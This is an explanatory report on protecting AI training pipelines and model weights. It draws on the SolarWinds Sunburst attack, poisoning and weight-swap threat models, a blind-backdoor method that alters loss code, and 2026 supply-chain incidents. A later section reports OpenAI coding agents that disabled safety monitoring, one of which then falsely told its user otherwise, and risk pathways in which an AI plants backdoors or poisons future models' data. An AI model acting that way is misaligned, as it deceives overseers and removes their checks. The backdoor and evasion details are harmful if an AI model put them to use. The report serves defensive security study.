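# Applying software build security to AI training pipelines and model weights

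## What was the Sunburst attack, and what in AI training corresponds to a software build?

Software build security concerns the step between writing a program and running it. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that customers' computers execute. Anyone who can interfere with this step can change what customers run without changing the source code. The best-known case is Sunburst, a backdoor (hidden code that gives an attacker access) that intruders added in 2020 to Orion, a network-monitoring product of the US company SolarWinds.

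Training is the comparable step in AI development. It computes a model's behaviour from data, so developers do not write that behaviour line by line. The result is stored as weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer then releases the weight files or runs them on its own machines for customers. An intruder who altered the weights during training could cause the developer to ship a tampered model under its own name, as SolarWinds shipped a tampered Orion.

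### The attack on SolarWinds

The intruders were inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before October 2019. SolarWinds later established that they made a test run that month. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, they added empty classes, blocks of code that do nothing, to see whether they could get code into a release. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* says the real backdoor went into Orion builds from 20 February 2020. The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' environment that June, and the company didn't learn of the attack until 12 December. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, though SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributes the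 operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

A second piece of malware, SUNSPOT, put the backdoor into Orion. It ran on the machine that compiled the product. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that worked on the investigation, sets out the sequence:

1. SUNSPOT started with the machine and looked once a second for a running copy of MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that drives the compiler.
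2. When it found one, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the project was Orion.
3. It compared a fingerprint of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a value that the intruders had stored in advance. If the two differed, it left the file alone.
4. If they matched, it saved a copy of the original and moved a version containing Sunburst into its place, before the compiler had read the file.
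5. The compiler ran as usual and built the backdoor into Orion.
6. When MsBuild.exe exited, SUNSPOT put the original file back and deleted the spare copy.

Most of SUNSPOT's design served to avoid a failed build, which would have prompted SolarWinds' developers to look for the cause. The fingerprint check in step 3 probably ensured that the replacement code would fit the file around it. The intruders also turned off compiler warnings for their own code and added a stop signal to halt SUNSPOT without leaving a file half swapped.

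SolarWinds' release process then signed the compiled file with the company's legitimate signature, according to CISA. The security firm FireEye, whose analysis Google Cloud now hosts, found several such signed updates on SolarWinds' download site.

Code review and signing had therefore both worked as designed without catching the change. A reviewer who opened InventoryManager.cs before step 4 or after step 6 would have seen clean code, and the signing system signed the file it received after step 5. The change happened between review and signing, and no check tied the reviewed source to the signed binary, so the intruders did not need to alter the source repository or steal the signing key. Investigators also started with the source. Nides, in *Working together*, describes how a team from the accounting firm KPMG went through two years of source code and found no malicious change, then found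 nothing unusual on the server that coordinated the builds, and only then reached the machine that did the compiling.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to the user, distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the source code is what its producer intended and that nobody modified it after acceptance. Build integrity means that the finished package was built from that unmodified source, following the producer's own build instructions. The Sunburst attack compromised Orion's build integrity but not its source integrity.

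Integrity also differs from confidentiality, which concerns who can read something. The SolarWinds intruders seem to have attacked both. They altered the product, and they also created and moved files that SolarWinds believes held its source code, although it could not determine the contents. For an AI developer, the corresponding breach of confidentiality is theft of the weights, which leaves the developer's own copy unchanged. A breach of integrity changes the model that customers use, and it may involve no theft. Stolen information can also help an intruder tamper. SUNSPOT contained the fingerprint of the exact file it would replace, so its makers had evidently seen that file. An intruder who has copied a model's weights can likewise take their time preparing an altered version.

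### Hashes, signatures and reproducible builds

The fingerprint in step 3 was a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash. Suppose a program's compiled file consists of the five letters "hello". SHA-256, a common hash function, gives this file a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalized, the hash begins 185f8db3, and the rest differs too.

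A signature binds a hash to a person or organisation. The program's developer, Ana, holds a private key, and her signing tool combines it with the hash to produce the signature. Anyone with her matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved a file with that hash. Suppose an intruder breaks into her download site and replaces "hello" with "Hello". A customer's computer hashes the download, gets 185f8db3, and rejects the file because Ana's signature covers 2cf24dba.

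Now suppose the intruder changes the source while Ana's compiler is running, as SUNSPOT did. The compiler produces "Hello". Ana's tool hashes that file, gets 185f8db3 and signs it. Every customer's check succeeds because the signature is genuine.

A second build can expose the change. Ben compiles Ana's published source on his own computer and gets the hash 2cf24dba. It differs from Ana's, so something went wrong in one of the builds. This check works only if untampered builds always produce the same hash. If the compiler wrote the time of day into the file, Ana and Ben would get different hashes even without an intruder. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. The project's purpose, according to one of its monthly reports (Reproducible Builds,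 2026), is to let several outside parties agree on whether someone compromised a build.

The method would not catch a backdoor that was already in the published source, because Ben would reproduce it. SLSA also warns that the rebuilders must be truly independent, because an attacker can compromise them all through a flaw in build software they share. The practice has still become routine. Since 9 May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has kept packages that fail a reproducibility check out of its next release, as Rudra reported in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (2026). By Reproducible Builds' count, 96.3% of the source packages for that release already reproduce on the most common type of processor. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results.

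### How training produces a model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Making one begins with data preparation, in which developers gather text, much of it from the web, filter it, remove duplicates and cut it into tokens, short pieces of text the model handles as numbers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that even a changed routing rule in the collection software can alter the make-up of a dataset while the data sources and training code stay the same.

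Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing time. The weights start at random values, and the training program then repeats the training step a very large number of times. In each step, the program takes a batch of text and has the model predict each next token. It then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions were from the real text. From the loss, it calculates the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight were increased. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

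Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. For a weight w with gradient g, and leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the early steps, typical settings give:

- m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
- v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages m and v are the optimizer state. Each step starts from the weights and averages produced by the previous step, so an alteration at any point affects every later step.

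Because long training runs can crash, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights partway through training, usually with the optimizer state. If a run resumed from the right weights but with Adam's m and v reset to zero, its next updates would differ from those of an uninterrupted run. A full checkpoint for Adam therefore holds about three numbers per weight: the weight itself, m and v.

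A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it further in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The developer then converts the weights for use, often by quantization, which stores each number at lower precision so that the model runs faster and takes less memory. Serving software loads the converted file and answers users' requests.

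Each of these stages reads files and writes new ones. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), therefore treats quantization as building a new artifact, with its own record to keep. A training pipeline is all the data, code, machines and steps that turn raw data into released weights. It is a chain of builds, each taking the previous one's output as an input.

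### Matching the parts

Before the security debate began, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy compared training to compilation in *Software 2.0* (2017). He described the dataset and the model's architecture as source code, and training as the process that compiles the dataset into a binary. Google (2023) concluded that if training is a build, the attacks that threaten builds also threaten training. However, Google classed training data as a dependency, whereas Karpathy had called it source code. The table treats data that the developer assembles as source code and material that arrives ready-made as a dependency.

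| Software build | In the Orion case | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | InventoryManager.cs and Orion's other source files | Training data, the code that defines the model's architecture, and settings such as the learning rate |
| Compiler | The compiler that MsBuild.exe drives | Training program and its framework, such as PyTorch or JAX |
| Dependencies | Outside code libraries | Outside datasets, pretrained weights from another developer, software libraries |
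| Build server | The machine that ran SUNSPOT | Training cluster, with its job scheduler and checkpoint storage |
| Binary | The signed Orion library file | Weights |
| Update server | SolarWinds' download site | Model hub such as Hugging Face, or the developer's own serving system |

### Where the match fails

SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and a pretraining dataset of billions of documents does not qualify. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that human review after every change to such a dataset may be infeasible, and that its contents often change without a new version number. A hash can establish that a dataset has not changed, but not that it is harmless. SolarWinds had clean source code to compare with the binary, whereas an AI developer may have no input that it can confidently call clean.

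Model weights are also harder to examine than a compiled program. Once investigators suspected Orion, they could decompile it, turning the binary back into something close to source code. CrowdStrike printed the injected source beside the decompiled version, and the two are nearly identical line for line. Sunburst still spent months in customers' networks, since readable code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it, but the code did settle whether Orion had been tampered with once people looked. Weights have no comparable readable form. In 2023 Google likened inspecting a model to reverse engineering a program in search of malware. In an April 2024 white paper, it distinguished the two more sharply, saying that engineers can feasibly work out what a binary does but can understand a model only in part, by observing its responses to a small fraction of all possible inputs. Those responses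 may not reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

Training also gives an intruder far more time. SUNSPOT had to check every second to reach one file before the compiler did. A large pretraining run lasts weeks or months, and its checkpoints sit in storage between sessions. Because restarting is so expensive, many training libraries let staff add new data or code during a run, as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe. Most software engineers would be alarmed if a build server accepted new source files during compilation. Much of the training work also consists of ad hoc steps that no central script records.

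The last difference undermines Ben's check, because two honest training runs with the same code and data do not normally produce bit-for-bit identical weights, even on the same machines. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a clean rerun would give a different hash, but so would a clean rerun of an honest training run, so the mismatch does not show that anyone tampered with the model. Retraining is also expensive, and the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* cites both problems in concluding that retraining cannot confirm a developer's list of what went into a model.

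AI training can sometimes be reproduced exactly, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling it "inherently non-reproducible". Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, judges full reproducibility "difficult but not impossible" and cites a team that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. Hatta adds that a developer can make training repeatable on one hardware platform and one software release with careful settings, but that an exact match is generally not guaranteed between a run on CPUs (general-purpose processors) and one on GPUs (the chips that do most AI training).

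## Where could someone alter a model, and who could do it?

The SolarWinds intruders needed to control only one build machine, and only while the compiler was reading its input. A training pipeline has many more openings because data, code and weights pass, over several months, through different systems controlled by different teams and suppliers.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged coding model would write poor code for everyone, and its developer would probably notice the lower test scores. A subverted one might write good code for most customers but put security holes into the programs of one government's contractors.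 Sunburst was closer to subversion, since Orion kept monitoring networks as its customers expected.

Some kinds of subversion are harder to detect than others. A general political bias is fairly easy to find because it shows whenever someone asks about politics. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne's main long-term concern is secret loyalties, where a model acts in the attacker's interest across many situations without any trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable enough for this, but expected that to change soon.

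### From raw data to the user

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Web pages and code that developers collect | None inside the company | The text itself, somewhere in the saved dataset |
| Purchased and post-training data | Example answers, labels, ratings | Usually a position at the developer or a data supplier | The stored examples, and records of who supplied them |
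| Data filters | The rules or models that decide which text to drop | Write access to the filter, or to the data that trains it | A changed filter file; known bad samples that get through |
| Training code and libraries | The calculation of the loss or the weight update | Write access to a code repository, package or build system | A code change; extra computing time and memory |
| Job scheduler and container images (packages of a program with its libraries) | Which code, data and settings a job loads | Administrator rights on the cluster, or control of a shared image | Job logs and image hashes, unless the attacker can edit those too |
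| Checkpoint storage | Saved weights or optimizer state | Write access to storage | A changed hash, if someone recorded the original |
| Conversion and quantization | The weights in the released file | Control of the conversion software | A mismatch when someone repeats the conversion |
| Serving system | Which weights answer users' requests | Permission to deploy models | A mismatch with the approved hash; deployment logs |
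| System prompt | The standing instructions that the developer puts before each conversation | Permission to edit serving settings | An edit log; the hash of the weights stays the same |

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into a future training set. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker doesn't know whether the developer will select the text, whether a filter will drop it, or what the model will learn from it. Filters offer less protection than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne start from an experiment in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to install a simple backdoor. An attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would have to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

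Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text. Outsiders can poison it only if a developer trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, in which case an organised group of users can reward the answers it wants the model to give. An attacker could also weaken a filter by replacing it or corrupting its training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant samples they know to be bad and check that the filter still catches them.

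Container images can spread a change widely. Many developers build theirs on a base image from a supplier such as the chip maker NVIDIA. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when NVIDIA updates its base image, the update reaches both the training jobs and the serving systems built on it. A tampered base image would reach them the same way, and no single list covers everything in an image.

Crude changes to a stored checkpoint are easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves zeros in the file, and adding random noise raises the loss well above the value in the training log. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee wrote that developers may be moving too fast to check for these signs. A weight swap, in which the attacker replaces the legitimate weights with ones prepared elsewhere, need not leave either sign, because the attacker can train the replacement until it performs like the original. Chaudhuri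 and colleagues warn that some model file formats can run code when opened, so a tampered download could also give an intruder access to the machine that loads it.

Quantization legitimately changes nearly every number in the file, so a developer cannot use the original checkpoint's hash to verify the converted version. But conversion is much easier to repeat than training, and Cesarano and Monperrus count it among the steps that a developer can check by rerunning them and comparing hashes.

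Once the model is in service, an attacker may not need to alter its weights. Settings in the serving system determine which model receives each request, and changing them can send users to a different model while every approved file stays intact. A new system prompt can also change the model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne note that it could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

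### Data poisoning, weight swaps and the order of concern

Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning first, in both pretraining and post-training. Attackers with no inside access can poison pretraining data, while post-training data gives an insider more control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne also cite recent methods that hide the poison in examples that look harmless, even to a checker who knows how the attack works. They rank weight swaps next because, as Banerjee's post explains, a swap gets around every defence of the training data. They give random noise and zeroed weights a low priority because both are easy to detect.

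Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (7 January 2026) argues that if a company cannot reliably stop people from swapping a deployed model, a swap is probably the easiest way to install a secretly loyal one. The attacker could fine-tune the replacement openly for that purpose, or just give it a different prompt, and the replacement would never go through the safety audit that the original had passed. The author suspects that the leading AI companies are in this position, but calls the note rough and gives no evidence from inside them.

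The two orders differ mainly because they are based on different attackers. An attacker with no access can only poison public data or contribute to public software, while one who can already deploy models has little reason to poison the training set, which is slower and less certain.

### Tampering with the training code

Neither order includes attacks on training infrastructure, the kind that most resembles Sunburst. Banerjee and Aarne consider such attacks "quite plausible" but leave them out of their report. They describe them as a way to slow down a rival's AI development, which would be sabotage, but altered training code can also subvert a model.

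Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed how. They changed only the code that computes the loss, the number that training tries to lower. For each batch the altered code computed the normal loss. It then made copies of some inputs, added a trigger, gave them the labels the attacker wanted, and computed a second loss on those. It returned a weighted sum of the two:

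loss = a × (loss on the real task) + b × (loss on the hidden task)

The unmodified optimizer then lowered the sum as usual, so the model learned both tasks. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker sees neither the training data nor the finished model. The code therefore has to set a and b automatically during the run so that neither task dominates.

The resulting models looked normal in ordinary use. An image classifier trained from scratch reached 65.3% accuracy with or without the backdoor, but the backdoored version labelled 99% of images containing a small pattern of pixels as "hen". A model that judged film reviews kept its accuracy of about 91%, but gave a positive rating to 98% of reviews that mentioned a chosen director, up from 53%. In a third experiment, a model built to count faces learned to identify four particular people when one pixel was switched off. It identified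 them with 62% accuracy, while its counting accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

The poisoned examples existed only in memory while the program ran, so a developer who checked the dataset would find nothing wrong, and its hash would be the same before and after training. The altered code was visible, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected careful review to find it. But in 2020, the automated tests in three popular open-source collections of training code checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers came out), not its value. The attack also used more time and memory, but a developer would need to know how much a normal run uses on the same machines to notice the increase. A lighter version that acted on a tenth of the batches added far less.

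As in the SUNSPOT attack, the inputs that people review can be clean while the normal build machinery produces the bad output. SUNSPOT changed one of Orion's source files only during the build. An intruder who changed the loss code only while a training job was loading it would also escape a review of the code repository.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, ranked code poisoning as the backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because one altered library can affect everyone who trains with it. The review overstates the case by saying that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed an attacker who knew the task, the general type of data and the likely model designs. Their models were small classifiers trained on two graphics cards, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work when pretraining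 a large language model, although the optimizer there also lowers whatever number the loss code returns.

Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software a defender would have to watch in a stack of 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to serving. For each role in the system, they searched for candidate projects with a language model's help and kept only those whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source. They then used each programming language's package manager to list all the projects' dependencies.

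| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 48 |
| Packages the projects declare directly | 4,664 |
| Packages after following dependencies of dependencies | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Further lines in the packages they pull in | 309 million |
| Total | About 392 million |

For every line of code in a project that the developer picked, nearly four more lines come with it. More than half of the code in the 48 projects belongs to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, that supports both training and serving.

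These figures describe a representative stack, not any one company's. They include serving software that isn't used in training, so they overstate how much code could alter a model during training. They are too low in other ways, because the count follows C and C++ projects only to their direct dependencies and omits links made only when the software runs, such as the one to the graphics card's driver. Most of the 392 million lines have little to do with calculating the loss, but a malicious package could change the loss code if it runs with permission to do so.

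Code tampering is a threat alongside weight swaps when an attacker has access to the developer's systems or controls a package the developer uses. A swap replaces one model, while an altered library can affect every model the developer trains with it until somebody notices.

### Whether the change would last

One objection is that all of this is hard to control. Banerjee calls the evidence on public-data poisoning mixed, and notes that poison added in pretraining has to survive every later stage, any of which may train it out. The choice of trigger also involves a trade-off. A backdoor that activates in all American code would probably show up in testing before release, while one triggered by an obscure phrase is much harder to find but affects only code containing that phrase.

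This reply is strongest for outsiders who poison pretraining data and weaker for attackers who act later in the pipeline. Poison in the post-training data has to survive fewer stages, and in some experiments backdoors have outlasted safety training. Weights swapped after the last training step go through no further training at all. Altered loss code trains the model on the hidden task in every batch that uses it, although later training with clean code might still weaken the result.

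An attacker's control also depends on what they can see. The blind attacker in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper could not check whether the backdoor had worked, but an intruder with lasting access to the cluster could test a checkpoint and try again. The SolarWinds intruders similarly made a trial run months before they inserted the real backdoor.

### States, insiders, suppliers and AI agents

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams and a record of attacks on industrial and nuclear equipment, and they can recruit a developer's staff as well as break in. The main thing that restrains them is the diplomatic damage if they are caught. Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, mostly by crudely poisoning public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or from stealing the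 weights.

Insiders are also moderately likely attackers, in their view. A junior engineer attracts little attention and may have direct access to data, training code and weights. An executive can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Requiring a second person's approval works against the engineer but may fail against an executive who can choose or pressure that person.

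The IAPS report does not give suppliers their own category and treats them mainly as a way for states to gain access. They deserve separate attention because they have access themselves. Data vendors write and label examples, cloud companies run the machines, and volunteers maintain many of the packages counted above. Developers can overlook suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the AI company Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its risk report of that February "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors rate a model's answers on these platforms, and developers can use the ratings in post-training.

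AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, now have some of engineers' access. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's production codebases. An agent could do damage because an outsider has manipulated it, or because it pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Anthropic analyses the second possibility in its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Two of the six main pathways to serious harm in the report are forms of tampering: putting backdoors into code to help future models, and poisoning those models' training data.

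In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. One turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring component from a program it was moving, then told the user that it had not. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and that both read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence in finishing a task, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

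Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rank the two cases among its most severe. Neither account mentions any change to training code or weights. The cases are weak evidence that an agent would set out to corrupt another model, but better evidence that an agent with access to edit a program can remove the checks on it without any hostile plan. A developer that relies on the agent's own account of its work may not find out.

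## What tampering has already reached AI developers?

By early December 2026, no AI developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had altered the weights of one of its leading models. Attackers have compromised the software around those models several times, mostly to steal credentials. In October 2026, a widely used AI library shipped with malware that its own release system had built and signed, much as SolarWinds's software had. Insiders have also interfered with training runs and changed the instructions given to a deployed model.

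### Malicious packages at OpenAI and Mistral

Most of the 2026 cases began at a package registry, a public site from which developers' tools automatically download shared code. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

In late March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of a lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. They published two malicious versions that gave them remote control of any computer that installed them. Registry staff removed both within a few hours, SecurityWeek reported, but the library gets more than 100 million downloads a week. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from the news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

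On 31 March an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The job helped sign the company's macOS apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, and had access to the certificate that identifies those apps as OpenAI's. A thief could have used the certificate to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps. OpenAI still replaced the certificate. It also reviewed every past use of the certificate with Apple's approval system and found no unauthorised changes in its published apps.

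OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The job referred to outside code by a movable label instead of the hash of an exact version, and it accepted new packages as soon as they were published. A one-day waiting period would have kept out a version that existed for only a few hours.

OpenAI had begun adding such waiting periods but had not finished when the next attack came. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that on 11 May the hacking group TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. The files carried valid provenance attestations because they came out of TanStack's own publishing process. They spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It infected the devices of two OpenAI employees who did not yet have the new settings.

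The worm stole credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories held the signing certificates for OpenAI's phone and desktop apps, so the company had to replace its certificates for the second time in five weeks. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no misuse of the stolen credentials and no change to any code.

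Neither post mentions model weights, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that its intellectual property, which presumably includes the weights, was compromised. It hired an outside forensics firm both times, but OpenAI wrote the public account itself.

The same worm reached the French AI company Mistral through a developer's device and published malicious versions of the libraries that customers use to call Mistral's models. These versions were available for roughly three hours. Mistral (2026) says that the npm versions could not run because they called a file that did not exist, and that the Python version searched Linux machines for credentials. Mistral found no effect on its infrastructure. The false Python release was easy to identify afterwards. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, notes that Mistral's repository contained no matching source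 version and no record of a release run.

### LiteLLM in March, and the breach at Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, by different routes.

The March attack came through Trivy, a scanner that looks for known flaws in software. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that a compromised version of Trivy could read the passwords for publishing releases, because every step of the release system shared one environment. The attackers then bypassed the build and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, leaving the library's source code unchanged. The malware searched each victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, according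 to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

Published accounts disagree about the timing and the number of downloads. The maintainers put the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) incorrectly gives 27 March. The maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of over 40,000.

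PyPI's figures are consistent with each other. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, which suggests that a little under half of all installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The same number of downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, far above the normal rate for all versions together. The maintainers' date is sound, but their figure of 40 minutes is probably too low.

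After the attack, the maintainers carried out a practical version of Ben's check. They compared the published files of earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the source code in the repository and found that every file matched.

One of the victims was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data and published samples. According to The Next Web, the data may include developers' rules for selecting and labeling their training data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

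Published accounts of the Mercor breach describe theft. None reports that anyone changed the examples Mercor was preparing, but none describes a check for changes either. Tampering would matter because developers use Mercor's data in post-training. An intruder who can copy a dataset cannot necessarily edit it, since read and write permissions are often separate. Still, to rule out poisoning, a customer would need either a hash of each delivery, taken before the breach, or another copy that the intruder could not have reached.

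### LiteLLM's signed malware in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March, separating the steps and reducing its use of stored passwords. Seven months later, an attacker used the new system to publish malware.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

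On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent platform. The platform's agents proposed code changes on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's source code, using an access token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The attacker copied this token and used it to take control of every repository. The attacker also stole two engineers' tokens.

The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked the first attempt, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed that requirement a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

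A malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00, froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. LiteLLM (2026) reports that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

The LiteLLM attack is the closest public parallel to Sunburst in AI software. In both cases, the normal build system built and signed malware from code that no reviewer had accepted. In the Sunburst attack, SUNSPOT swapped one file while the compiler was starting, whereas LiteLLM's attacker pointed the release system at a different repository. The second method is simpler but leaves more traces, since a build log would show where the code came from. Customers ran Sunburst for months before anyone found it, while the malicious LiteLLM release was available for less than three hours.

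Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security firm Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM release. Within four and a half hours of the upload, someone was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as a familiar crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

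LiteLLM passes requests to models that others have trained, so a malicious version does not by itself affect a training run. But it can steal credentials for the systems where training happens. An attacker could also use it to alter prompts or answers without changing any weights, because it sits between the user and the model.

### Disrupted training at ByteDance

The best-known case of interference with training itself happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In August 2024 the company dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a research project in its advertising technology team. Rumours put the damage at tens of millions of dollars on a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company called the rumours exaggerated and said its large language models were unaffected.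 ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said the tampering took place in June and July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages for breach of contract, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, which saw the ruling. ByteDance has appealed.

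What he did is still in dispute. In a podcast released in October 2026, he said that he had used a GPT model to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. He put it at about five times in ten days, and said that the other intern had been taking computing time from colleagues. He rejected the word "poisoning". On the same day, five former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises their claims, which date the sabotage from March to the end of July 2024. They say that they found the following in files from his personal directory:

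- an optimizer that moved the weights in the direction that increased the loss
- a change that doubled the size of each update while the log showed normal values
- code that shuffled the training data according to the current time instead of a fixed setting, so that nobody could repeat a failed run and find the cause
- a very small random chance that one machine would skip its exchange of data with the others, which froze the whole job
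- a backdoor on a shared disk that accepted commands from elsewhere

The first two are tiny edits. In Adam's update rule, changing the minus sign to a plus would reverse training, and doubling the learning rate would double the size of every step.

The colleagues also allege that the intern altered stored weights. They say the first target was LlamaGen, an image-generation research project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. It relied on an existing language model to turn written descriptions into numbers from which the image model could learn. The colleagues say the intern added noise to the language model's weights, so the image model would have trained on corrupted descriptions even though its own code and pictures were intact.

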